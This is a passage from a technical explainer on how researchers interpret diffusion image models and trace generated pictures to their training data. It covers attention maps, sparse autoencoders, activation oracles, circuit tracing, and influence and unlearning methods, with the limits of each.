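Changing an activation shows how the rest of the network responds to it. Researchers can also read the activations without changing them, to see how much of the finished image they already contain. In the example of the dog on the beach, the activations might show that the dog will be on the left even when the denoised estimate is still a blur. Researchers would need further tests to find out which activations put the dog there.

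### Heat maps for words

In a U-Net with cross-attention, every position in the image gives each word of the prompt a weight. If q_p is the query at position p and k_j is the key for word j, the weight is

a_pj = exp(q_p · k_j/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q_p · kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the query. The weights at each position add up to 1, and the position receives the words' values mixed in those proportions. The weights for "dog" at all positions form a small heat map.

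*What the DAAM* (Tang, Pandey and colleagues, 2022) combines these maps for Stable Diffusion. Generating one image produces many maps, because the network has several attention layers and runs at every denoising step. DAAM enlarges the maps to the size of the image and adds them up over all layers and steps. To get an outline, it keeps the pixels that reach a chosen fraction of the summed map's highest value, such as 40 percent.

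The researchers outlined by hand the objects in 150 images generated from ordinary captions. DAAM scored 45.4 on average precision, which measures how well two sets of regions match on a scale from 0 to 100, and random regions scored 15.0. Systems trained to outline objects scored at most 24.1 because they could recognize only 80 kinds of object. On those 80 kinds, they scored at least 74.4 and DAAM scored 53.7.

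The maps for numerals covered unusually little of the image. For the prompt "two open laptops on a small round table", the model drew four laptops, and the map for "two" was empty. Tang and colleagues suggest that coverage was low because the model handles numbers poorly.

Summing attention maps over steps hides any change during denoising. If attention to "dog" began on the right and moved to the left, the summed map would show both places. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) kept a separate map for each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 60 prompts with 16 seeds each. They measured each map's spread by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each position's share of the map's total. For a bird on a branch, the maps changed most in the early steps and only slightly in the late ones. They divide the run into four phases, but they chose that number for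 the display and do not claim that other models share the pattern.

Masking gives a different kind of map, which doesn't rely on words. In *Explaining generative diffusion models via visual analysis for interpretable decision-making process*, Park, Ju and Lee (2024) multiply the noisy state at one step by a random mask of zeros and ones. They run the network on the masked and original states and compare the outputs. Masks that barely change the output's structure get more weight. The weighted average of many masks is highest at the positions that matter most to that structure. In Stable Diffusion, the early maps highlighted a horse's head or a bicycle's handlebars, and later ones spread to the rest of the scene. A companion method uses gradients to find which activations in a chosen layer most affect the sum of the network's output.

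Both methods explain the output of a single step but don't follow the effect through to the finished image. Masking also produces states unlike those in training. Removing half of the numbers from nearly pure noise reduces the state's vector length by about 29 percent, the same problem that spoils a straight-line mixture of two starting noises.

### Why a matching map need not show a cause

If the starting noise makes the left side of the image slightly more dog-like than the right, queries on the left will match the key for "dog" better, and the attention map will be brightest there. With another seed, both the dog and the bright region may be on the right. The map matches the dog's position in both images, but the word is the same, so it can't explain the difference between them. The attention weights may still help to form the dog, since they deliver the word's value to that side. But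 the match between the map and the finished dog doesn't show whether attention determined the dog's position or followed one that the noise had already made more likely.

The weights also don't reflect the size of the values they multiply. A word with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to a position, and one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 3 contributes 0.3. The map would make the first word look nine times as important, although the second contributes more than three times as much.

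A third difficulty is that the text encoder mixes information between words before the image network receives them. DAAM's maps for punctuation and conjunctions covered 37 to 44 percent of the image, more than those for nouns or verbs. Tang and colleagues suggest that punctuation gathers information from the whole prompt. A comma's large map may therefore reflect the words around it, and deleting the comma might change very little.

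A more direct test would change a word and generate the image again. Tang and colleagues tried changing the input in pilot experiments, but the new images were so different that the team chose attention instead. Such large changes make it hard to assign pixels to words, but they are evidence of what the input affects. Xiao and Legrady warn that people may take attention maps as proof of cause, and told participants in their user study to treat the maps as summaries.

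### Predicting the layout in the first step

Attention maps start from the words of the prompt, so they can't find anything the prompt doesn't mention. Sparse autoencoders start from the activations. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has numbers at each position, so any one number usually takes part in several. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation x as a sum of a few features from a much larger set:

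x ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Each fᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, zᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum as close to x as possible while letting only a few zᵢ be nonzero. Ideally, each feature will then correspond to something recognisable, such as fur or sand.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used this method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For 200,000 prompts, they recorded what three cross-attention blocks added to the network's activations at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. At each position, the autoencoder represented the 1,280 recorded values using 10 or 20 active features out of 5,120.

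To name the features, the researchers generated images from another 40,000 prompts and had vision models outline and label the objects. A feature received an object's label if the area where it was active overlapped the object's outline closely enough. The threshold was 0.5 for intersection over union, the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover.

The researchers then used the labelled features to predict where each noun in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the finished image. Predictions from the U-Net's bottleneck during the first step, before the sampler's first update, had an average intersection over union of about 0.26. For two regions of equal size, this means each covers about 41 percent of the other. The denoised estimate at that point showed no recognisable objects. Accuracy rose until about the middle of denoising and then levelled off.

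An overlap of 0.26 means the prediction is only rough. The bottleneck has only 8 by 8 positions, and guessing that the main object is near the centre would produce some overlap. At the first step, the features accounted for only 56 to 63 percent of the variance in the bottleneck's activations, so the autoencoder left out much that might matter.

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and prompt fix the image's layout, so the input to the first step must already contain that layout in some form. The new finding is that the network's first pass turns some of this layout information into features simple enough to compare with ordinary nouns.

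### Editing features early, midway and late

Tinaz and colleagues also changed the bottleneck features during generation. To move an object, they added its features in one quarter of the image and subtracted them elsewhere. They tried this with ten objects, including a dog, in all four quarters. To change the style, they added a single feature, such as one for cartoons, at every position.

A segmentation model determined each object's final position. A style edit counted as successful if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the target concept. The last column gives the perceptual difference (LPIPS) between the images before and after the style edit.

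| Stage of the edit | Object in requested quarter | Style edit successful | Change in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance would put the object in the requested quarter 25 percent of the time. In one middle-stage attempt to move a large book to the top left, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner became a book. This supports other evidence that layout settles early, though the edit strength for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage and only 400 in the middle one. Even the weaker middle-stage edits distorted the images, so stronger ones might not have worked better.

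The style scores are weaker evidence than they look, because any increase in similarity counts as a success, and a change unrelated to the style might pass about half the time. The average increase is better evidence that style edits worked best in the middle stage, where it was three times as large as in either of the other stages. Early style edits mostly rearranged the scene.

The early edits had to be strong partly because a U-Net's shortcuts carry information around the bottleneck. The unconditional estimate used in guidance also bypassed the edit.

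### Asking questions about an unfinished image

A sparse autoencoder produces features that researchers still have to label. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu trained a language model, known as an activation oracle, to answer questions about a diffusion model's activations.

The researchers generated one image with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for each of 500,000 prompts. They recorded activations at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, where the noise levels were about 10.5, 3.3 and 0.87. Another AI model wrote roughly 2.5 million question–answer pairs, some about details given in the prompt and others about details visible only in the image. For the prompt "capital letter a", a pair of the second kind might be "What colour is the letter?" and "dark green".

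A small network condenses the activations from 1,024 image positions into 64 vectors. The language model receives these vectors in place of 64 words, followed by the question. Training adjusts both the small network and the language model to make the correct answer more probable. The researchers trained a separate oracle for each of the three steps, and each oracle took about nine days to train on one graphics processor.

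They tested the oracles on 1,000 new images, with 3,000 questions of each kind. For comparison, they gave a somewhat larger vision model the denoised estimate from the same step, decoded into pixels. They also ran the oracle with no activations, and with activations from the wrong image. These are the shares of correct answers at step 6:

| Information available | Details in the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
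|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from the wrong image | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision model with the denoised estimate | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Activations from the right image | 55.3% | 66.6% |

In the main tests, the same model wrote the questions and judged the answers, so Yamamoto and colleagues used a different judge for the scores in the table. The two judges agreed on more than 90 percent of the oracle's answers.

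The oracle scored 29 points higher with the right activations than with the wrong ones, which shows that it relies on information about the particular run. The comparison with the vision model is less conclusive because the oracle had trained on more than two million answers about this diffusion model's images, while the vision model was an off-the-shelf model given unfamiliar blurs. In the model with two possible images, the sign of the first, faint denoised estimate already revealed the final image. A vision model trained on denoised estimates might learn to use similarly faint cues.

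It's also unclear how much the oracle can predict about the effect of a particular seed, because each prompt came with only one image. The activations contain information about the prompt, so the oracle may have learned what Stable Diffusion usually draws for similar prompts. It did beat a language model that received the prompt itself, but that model hadn't been trained on what Stable Diffusion usually draws. A stricter test would generate "a dog on a beach" from many seeds and ask the oracle each time which side the dog will be on. Knowing the prompt alone would give no advantage, since it would be the same for every image.

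### What becomes readable first

Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions about unprompted details into 12 categories. Between steps 6 and 21, accuracy improved least for layout, lighting, viewpoint and the presence of objects, which suggests these were already readable at step 6. It improved much more for texture, clothing, hair, colour and the exact kind of object. Most of the gain for colour and material came between steps 6 and 13, while the number of objects became much easier to read only between steps 13 and 21.

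A small improvement can have other explanations. Questions about whether something is present usually have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing does fairly well. A low score can mean that the information isn't in the activations yet or that the oracle hasn't learned to extract it.

These steps aren't commitment times, the points at which features become hard to reverse, because a feature may reach that point before a given method can read it. In the prompt-switching study by Ada Görgün, Fawaz Sammani and colleagues, a new prompt had to introduce colour and some other concepts early. Yet the oracle got much better at reading colour after step 6.

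Text tokens can also contain information about the image, because text and image tokens exchange information in diffusion transformers. Yamamoto and colleagues read only the image tokens, but they describe an October 2026 study by Omer Dahary and colleagues that read the text tokens. In images of a single person, those tokens contained substantial information about the finished picture even at early steps.

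### Using the readings to find components

If the oracle's answers depended only on accidental patterns in the activations, training the diffusion model to change those answers shouldn't change the images to match. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by adding adapters to the model and training them until the oracle gave a different answer at step 6. To get pencil sketches, for instance, they made "Pencil" a more probable answer than "Photography" to a question about the medium.

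They compared this method with one that used the vision model in place of the oracle, and with Concept Sliders, which train an adapter from pairs of prompts. Each method had to keep the average image change below a limit on DreamSim, another measure of perceptual difference. The table gives the share of images that a judge thought showed the requested attribute, averaged over eight attributes such as watercolour, rain and a plain background.

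| Limit on change | Vision model | Concept Sliders | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 17% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 57% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 76% | 81% |

The oracle's advantage was largest under the tightest limit on how much the image could change, though under that limit it did worse than both alternatives at producing plain backgrounds. Each attribute had only 32 prompts, and the researchers chose the strength of each edit on the same prompts they used for the scores.

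They also used the oracle to look for the parts of the diffusion model behind an attribute. They generated pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red or a blue door. They then scored 1,375 components, mostly attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. If w_a and w_b are a component's outputs in the two runs, its score is

(w_a − w_b) · g

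where g is the average rate at which the oracle's preference between the two answers changes with that output. The average covers a series of inputs between those of the two runs. The score estimates how much of the difference between the oracle's answers comes from that component.

To check the scores, the researchers generated the first image again, replacing the top components' outputs at every step with those from the second run. Replacing the top eight changed the attribute to the second image's value in 65 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for eight components chosen with the vision model and 9 percent for eight random ones. Replacing 32 components from the oracle's ranking raised the share to 86 percent.

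This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correct answer from the oracle, because the replacements are values the model produced for a similar image. But the experiment only explains differences that come from the prompt. It could find components that respond to "a dog on the left" and "a dog on the right", but different components might matter when the prompt stays the same and the noise determines the side.

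Some components matter for nearly every attribute. The first block's MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, scored highly for all of them. To test whether other components were specific to particular attributes, the researchers trained adapters on only eight components at a time. Adapters trained on the components selected for the requested attribute produced it in 34 percent of images, compared with 17 percent for components selected for a different attribute and 8 percent for random components.

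The important components may also vary between prompts. In *DreamReader*, a toolkit for experiments of this kind, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained small edits that make SDXL Turbo add spectacles. For a picture of Simba, the edit worked in the part of the U-Net that shrinks the image, but for Jack Sparrow it worked best in the part that expands it.

A component can also suppress a concept. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2025), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, treat parameters as components and estimate how much each one contributes to a concept. They found that removing components with positive contributions erases the concept, while removing those with negative contributions strengthens it. A list of the components that help produce a dog would therefore miss the ones that suppress it. Because the parameters are the same for every image, these scores describe how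 the model handles the concept in general and don't explain what happened in one run.

### Tracing one feature to its sources

A component score doesn't show how one feature leads to another inside the network. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces these connections in FLUX.1 [schnell], a version of FLUX that makes an image in four steps. It uses circuit tracing, a method from research on language models.

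The main obstacle is the MLP in each block. It is nonlinear, so the effect of one incoming feature depends on all the others. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations before or after an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer in which few features are active at once:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), output ≈ Vz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W and V are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constants. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for the text stream and one for the image stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features for an input of 3,072 numbers, and also takes the denoising step into account. At the same sparsity, transcoders were about as accurate as sparse autoencoders, or slightly more accurate.

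To explain why a feature was active, the researchers build a version of the network, specific to that run, in which everything between features is linear. They replace each MLP with its transcoder and add back the transcoder's error. They also fix the attention weights, and the scaling factors that keep activations in a normal range, at their values from the run. For this input, the modified network gives exactly the same output as the original.

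The target feature's value before ReLU is now a constant plus a sum of contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors, prompt tokens and the noisy latent. Each earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight, and a single backward pass through the network gives all the weights. Take an invented example in which the target is a feature for red and the prompt asks for a white stop sign:

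| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop sign" feature | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "White" feature | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Everything else | | | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

The total is positive, so the red feature is active despite the word "white". Without the first contribution, the total would be −0.6 and the feature would be off.

The program then applies the same calculation to the sources themselves, repeatedly picking those with the most influence on the target and tracing them back, for up to 1,000 backward passes. This takes about 40 minutes on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 points, because the same feature can be active at many positions. Combining those positions leaves 900 to 1,000 points. The researchers then keep the features that carry 80 percent of the influence in each stream and the connections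 that carry 98 percent of what remains, which leaves roughly 400 points and a tenth of the connections.

The contributions add up exactly before pruning, but they may not predict exactly what would happen if a source changed. In the real network, turning off the "stop sign" feature could change the attention weights and switch other features on or off, and the frozen version leaves out these changes.

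Named features account for only part of the total in a pruned graph. For targets in the image stream, features account for 46 percent, errors for 30 percent and the inputs for 12 percent, and pruning removes the rest. For targets in the text stream, features account for 84 percent.

### Testing the graphs on new images

Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find hypotheses worth testing. They then changed the activations of the relevant features during generation. In ten experiments, annotators who did not know which change had been made compared the resulting images with unmodified ones.

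Across 20 targets, the text stream carried 90 percent of the attribution at the first of the four steps and 5 percent at the last. This led to the first hypothesis, that suppressing the text features for "cat" would remove the cat only in the early steps. Doing so during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 percent of images, while doing so during the last two never removed it in 36 attempts.

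Another experiment looked at colours that the training data make unlikely, as in a white stop sign or a blue pomegranate, where the model tends to draw the usual red. The researchers suppressed a feature for red along with three others, and compared different ways of choosing those three. Each row of the table covers 240 images, from eight prompts with 30 seeds each:

| How the three other features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
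|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature suppressed alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with red | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's features scored 5.4 points higher than features that are often active together with red, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, though that difference shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 when a vision-language model labelled the images. The graph's advantage was clearer on FLUX.1 [dev]. Among images where the unmodified model drew the usual red, the vision-language model labelled 82 percent as corrected with the graph's features and 63 percent with the co-active ones.

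The researchers multiplied the activations by −80, which pushes them strongly in the opposite direction. This shows that the features can change the colour, but removing their original contribution would require setting the activations to zero.

The text features for number seem to distinguish more from fewer without specifying an exact count. For "five red apples", the features for several neighbouring numbers were active at once. On prompts asking for five objects, the unmodified model drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.3, and amplifying those for "seven" raised it to 8.1. But amplifying those for "five" raised it from 5.3 to 6.4, further from the requested number.

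Mazur and colleagues also found features for "left" and "right" in the text stream. With prompts such as "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right", multiplying the "right" feature's activation by 10 and the "left" feature's by −10 put the red object in the right half of the image in 85 percent of cases. Multiplying only the "left" feature's activation by −10 did so in 39 percent. Tripling the strength of the paired change made 59 of 80 images unrecognisable.

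This wouldn't explain our dog's position, because "a dog on a beach" doesn't say left or right. The left and right features are active on the words "left" and "right", and the researchers found no clearly interpretable features for position in the image stream. One could compare the graph for a dog feature at a patch on the left with the graph for a patch on the right. But the word "dog" is available to both patches, and the difference may depend on why one of them gives it more attention. The method doesn't explain that because it freezes the attention weights.

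Each graph also explains only one feature in one layer, at one position and one step. At 40 minutes per graph, tracing a single image feature at all 1,024 positions and all four steps would take about 114 days on one H100. The graphs cover only the first 16 blocks, so the remaining 41 could still change the final image in ways that no graph shows.

### Information the model doesn't use

An activation can predict the image without affecting it. Suppose the network computes which side of the image the dog will be on and stores the result in two activations, a₁ and a₂, but later layers use only a₂. An oracle could read the side perfectly from a₁, but only changing a₂ would move the dog.

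Mazur and colleagues found something similar in prompts such as "a room without a cat". The text stream contained features for emptiness that were active on "without", so the network had registered the negation in some form. It still drew a cat in 91 percent of the images. Multiplying the emptiness features by 30 raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 percent, while suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images. The model used the mention of a cat but made little use of the negation.

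A failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, though. If later layers could get the dog's side from either a₁ or a₂, changing only one might have no effect, even though the network relies on the pair. An edit can also fail because it comes too late. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the oracle could read details from the prompt about equally well at all three steps. In FLUX, suppressing the text features for "cat" had no effect in the last two steps. The experiments read and changed different parts of different models, but they suggest that information from the prompt can remain readable after its influence has faded.

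Tinaz and colleagues found the same pattern for layout. The bottleneck features predicted an object's position better midway through denoising than at the first step. Yet editing them midway put the object in the requested quarter of the image only 35 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent early on. By then, the features may mostly reflect a position already present in the noisy state, which can reach the output through the U-Net's shortcuts.

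## Can an image be traced to training examples?

The network's activations depend on weights learned from the training images, so those images must be part of the explanation for any picture it generates. Researchers usually ask the counterfactual question of whether the picture would have been different without certain training images. An exact answer requires removing those images, retraining the model from scratch, and generating from the same starting noise, prompt and settings.

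The answer can depend on how many training images one removes. In the model with two possible images, suppose the training set contains 100 copies of −1, a dog on the left, and 100 copies of +1, a dog on the right. The deterministic run from x = 4 at σ = 5 ends at +1. Removing one copy of +1, or even 50, doesn't change that. The result switches to −1 only after 79 of the 100 are removed, so the copies together determine where the run ends, although no single copy does.

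### Estimating influence from gradients

Retraining once for every training image would take far too long, so most methods estimate the effect. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to deep networks in 2017, give training image i the score

g_Vᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on image i with respect to the network's weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, measures how strongly the training data constrain each weight. Removing image i from training shifts the weights by roughly H⁻¹gᵢ. g_V is the gradient of some measure of the generated image, usually the model's denoising loss on it. The product of g_V and the weight shift estimates how much that loss would rise without image i, so a high score means that training on image i helped lower the loss.

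Suppose an invented network has two weights, with gᵢ = (2, 1), g_V = (1, 3), and a diagonal H with entries 10 and 1. The score is 2 × 1/10 + 1 × 3/1 = 3.2. The second weight contributes 3 of this and the first only 0.2, because the data constrain the first weight ten times more strongly.

For a network with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries. TRAK, a method by Sung Min Park and colleagues, avoids a matrix this large by projecting the gradients onto a few thousand random directions, and it averages the scores over several trained models. Even so, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that gradient methods can require nearly as much computation as training the model. A variant called D-TRAK replaces the usual loss, the denoising error, with the squared size of the network's output. This works better, but nobody has fully explained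 why.

### Different examples at different steps

Since a picture's features settle at different noise levels, different training images might matter for different features. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Journey, Not the Destination* by calculating TRAK scores at individual denoising steps. At each step, they asked which training images made the model more likely to produce the pictures still reachable from that noisy state. To save computation, they used the denoised estimate in place of those pictures.

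In one example from Georgiev and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model generated a horse. The share of continuations that a classifier recognised as horses rose quickly between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. The training images with the highest scores began to show horses at around step 575. Once a horse was almost certain, the images with the most negative scores, which push the path away from the finished picture, also showed horses. The researchers suggest that no training image could steer the path away from a horse by then, so the remaining influences concerned other features, such as its colour. Some training images pushed the path towards the finished picture at early steps and away from it at later ones.

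To check the scores, they trained models on 100 random halves of each dataset and tested whether the summed scores of the included images predicted each model's loss. Only TRAK's scores were predictive along the whole path on both CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO, though pixel similarity was competitive near the start on CIFAR-10. They also removed the 200 to 1,000 top-scoring images for a given noisy state, retrained, and used the new model only between steps 400 and 300. This changed the pictures more than removing the images most similar in pixels or CLIP features did. The result is good evidence that influence at a particular step is real, but it measures a shift across 5,000 continuations, so it doesn't show which training images shaped any one picture.

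### Unlearning the generated image

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, turned the problem around. They make the model forget the generated image, then check which training images it has become worse at denoising. The score for training image zᵢ is

L(zᵢ, θ′) − L(zᵢ, θ)

where L is the denoising loss, θ the original weights and θ′ the weights after unlearning. A penalty protects the weights that matter most for the rest of the data. With a very small unlearning step, this reduces to the influence formula, which gives the same result if the training image and the generated image swap places. A larger step avoids some of that formula's approximations.

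The unlearning takes about two minutes, but measuring the loss on every training image brings the total to 2.28 hours for one generated picture. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small network as a faster substitute. They first ran an improved version of the slow method on 5,000 generated images, ranking 10,000 similar training images for each. The network learned from these rankings to place influential training images close to the generated one in a space of image and text features. Finding the influential images then takes a similarity search of 18.7 milliseconds, compared with 21.5 seconds to generate the picture.

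The small network learns only to rank the training images, so its list could look the same whether one photograph dominated or thousands each contributed a little.

### Removing the images and retraining

Both studies used the strictest available test on 110 pictures generated by a model trained on MS-COCO's 118,287 images. For each picture and each method, the researchers removed the highest-ranked training images, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the picture again from the same noise and prompt. Training one model takes about 16 hours on an A100 graphics processor. The MS-COCO experiments in the 2024 study took about 77,000 processor-hours, or nearly nine years on a single A100.

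The table gives the average CLIP similarity between the original and regenerated images, so lower numbers mean a bigger change. DINO is the predecessor of the DINOv2 vision network.

| How the removed images were chosen | Time per picture | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | | 0.786 | 0.785 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 0.765 | 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 0.731 | 0.644 |
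| DINO similarity | 12 milliseconds | 0.741 | 0.627 |
| Unlearning | 2.3 hours | 0.735 | 0.636 |
| Improved unlearning | 2.3 hours | 0.715 | 0.580 |
| Trained similarity search | 19 milliseconds | 0.737 | 0.605 |

Removing 500 random images lowers the similarity to 0.786, and removing 4,000 random images makes no further difference, so most of that change probably comes from retraining itself. Removing the best list of 500 lowers the similarity by only another 0.07, so on average the retrained model still makes a fairly similar picture. Removing 4,000 listed images, about 3.4 percent of the dataset, has a much clearer effect, but at that size ordinary visual similarity works about as well as D-TRAK or the original unlearning method.

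Removing the 500 images that the 2024 method chose raised the model's loss on the generated picture as much as removing about 57,500 random ones. The chosen images clearly mattered more than average, but this also means that the model can lose nearly half its training set with little damage to a given picture. The damage was fairly specific to the target pictures. After 4,000 images were removed, similarity was 0.61 for the target pictures, 0.83 for pictures from related prompts and 0.79 for pictures from unrelated prompts.

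Retraining Stable Diffusion this way would take too much computing, so for version 1.4 the 2025 study checked only whether the fast search agreed with the slow ranking. Agreement depended heavily on text features, which suggests that the slow method's scores largely reflect how similar the captions are. Such scores would do little to explain the dog's position, because few captions mention which side a dog is on.

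The training data for the MS-COCO models also included mirrored copies of the photographs. For "a dog on a beach", the data therefore contains as many dogs on the left as on the right, and removing a photograph removes both versions. Removing photographs could still move the dog in the image generated from a particular starting noise, but it shouldn't make either side more common overall.

### Attribution to one concept

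An influence score for a whole picture, such as a dog on a beach, doesn't separate the training images that influenced the dog from those that influenced the beach. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) separates them by changing both gradients in the influence formula. The gradient for the generated picture uses the difference between the network's predictions with and without the concept, for example with "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and with "pencil drawing". The gradient for each training image uses the direction that would pull the denoised estimate towards that image. The method also scales the gradients so that no noise level dominates.

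One test of Concept-TRAK used a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles to generate red triangles. Two methods that trace the whole image, D-TRAK and DAS, ranked only blue triangles in their top ten training examples. Concept-TRAK's lists had the right shape 80 percent of the time when it traced shape, and the right colour 90 percent of the time when it traced colour. On CelebA-HQ portraits whose combination of attributes never appeared in training, Concept-TRAK scored 97 percent and DAS 67 percent. When the combination had appeared in training, DAS did slightly better, with 96 percent to Concept-TRAK's 92.

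These scores only measure whether the retrieved images contain the concept, so a search for images labelled "triangle" would score perfectly without measuring influence. The Attribution by Customization benchmark is more convincing because the images that taught the model the concept are known. A model first learns a new concept from a few images, and the method must then find them among 100,000 others. On 48 generated samples, TRAK put 4 percent of the known images in its top ten and Concept-TRAK put 95.5 percent. Scaling the gradients alone raised the result from 56.4 to 95.5 percent.

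Park, Lai and colleagues argue that retraining on random subsets is a poor test for common concepts. If more than half the portraits include glasses, many portraits with glasses remain after half the data is removed, and the model may need only a few to learn what glasses look like. They treat this as a flaw in the test, but it also means that no particular example is necessary when many can teach the model the same thing, which matters for measuring influence.

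### Comparing responses along the path

In October 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduced CADT in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*. CADT compares how the network responds to a factor as the noise falls. The researchers give the network the same noisy state twice, once with the factor in the condition and once with a replacement, and subtract the activations. Repeating this at several noise levels shows how strong the response is and in which direction it changes. They do the same for every training image and rank the images by how closely their responses match the generated picture's, giving less weight to variation that is common across the training set.

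The table shows the percentage of top-ranked images that had the right class, style or object.

| Test | Images counted | Best earlier method | CADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, broad class | Top 5 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-100, exact class | Top 5 | 18.5 | 21.7 |
| Five painting styles | Top 10 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Style, in pictures of a cat or dog | Top 10 | 21.3 | 88.7 |
| Object, in the same pictures | Top 10 | 3.0 | 14.7 |

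The last two rows are based on only 30 generated pictures, and even CADT mostly failed to find the right animal. Results from a simplified version of the method show the value of following the path more clearly. On the broad classes, this version scored 13.7 percent when it used only the strength of the response, and adding its change from step to step raised the score to 31.6 percent.

In another test, the researchers deliberately mislabelled animal photographs as plants before training. For generated plants, these photographs made up 37.5 percent of CADT's top ten, compared with 33.5 percent of D-TRAK's. An ordinary cosine comparison of the same records reached 50.7 percent, so CADT's more elaborate weighting made it worse at this task.

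Twelve pairs of butterfly photographs had nearly equal Concept-TRAK scores. The median distance between the network's responses was 0.656 for the two photographs in a pair, compared with 0.451 for different noise samples of one photograph. Photographs with nearly equal scores can therefore differ in when and how the network responds to them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues retrained models without CADT's top-ranked paintings and found that they shifted more than models retrained without randomly chosen paintings. They compared the models and their training but didn't regenerate pictures from the same noise, so the test doesn't establish that the paintings affected any particular picture.

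### When no single example is needed

Earlier experiments found that models trained on separate data can turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect when they removed a random 40 percent of the training data and retrained from scratch. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity portraits made nearly identical faces from the same noise. Their outputs diverged when both began to memorise their own training images.

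If a model trained without a particular photograph still generates the same picture, the photograph wasn't necessary for it. When the training dataset is large and varied, removing any one photograph may therefore have almost no effect on most generated pictures, and ranking photographs by their influence may mostly mean ordering tiny effects.

This can be consistent with the results of targeted removal. A random split leaves roughly the same proportion of dogs on beaches in each half, so both models learn similar distributions. Removing the 500 most influential images thins out the small region of the distribution around the generated picture. Similarly, with the 200 training examples of −1 and +1, removing half of each kind leaves the boundary where it was, while removing 79 copies of +1 moves it past the starting noise.

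The evidence therefore supports tracing a typical generated image to a group of similar training images more than to any one of them. Scoring training images individually can miss the group's effect because its images may interact, as Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues acknowledge. For example, removing either of two near-duplicates could have no effect, while removing both could have a large one. Shapley values, which average an example's effect over many subsets, are one way to divide the group's effect among its images.

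Individual training examples may matter more for fine detail than for layout. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared models trained on separate sets of faces. When each set had 10,000 to 100,000 images, the models' outputs converged if denoising began at high noise but still differed at low noise. The dog's position usually settles at high noise, where the models agree, so a single training photograph is more likely to explain an odd patch of fur than which side of the beach the dog is on.

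### Copies, rare concepts and artists' styles

A single training example matters most when no other example could replace it, and memorised images are the clearest case. Georgiev and colleagues describe memorisation as a special case of attribution, in which a few nearly identical training images are responsible for the output. The ideal denoiser always finishes on a training image, so it could not produce that image if every copy were removed from the training set.

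Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that full memorisation and generalisation are incompatible in diffusion models. But Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted some training images from models that usually make new pictures. How much a model memorises depends partly on its size. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, predicted the size at which memorisation takes over by comparing the training loss of a model that memorises with that of one that generalises. They tested this on synthetic and simplified image data, so the prediction may not hold for a model like FLUX.

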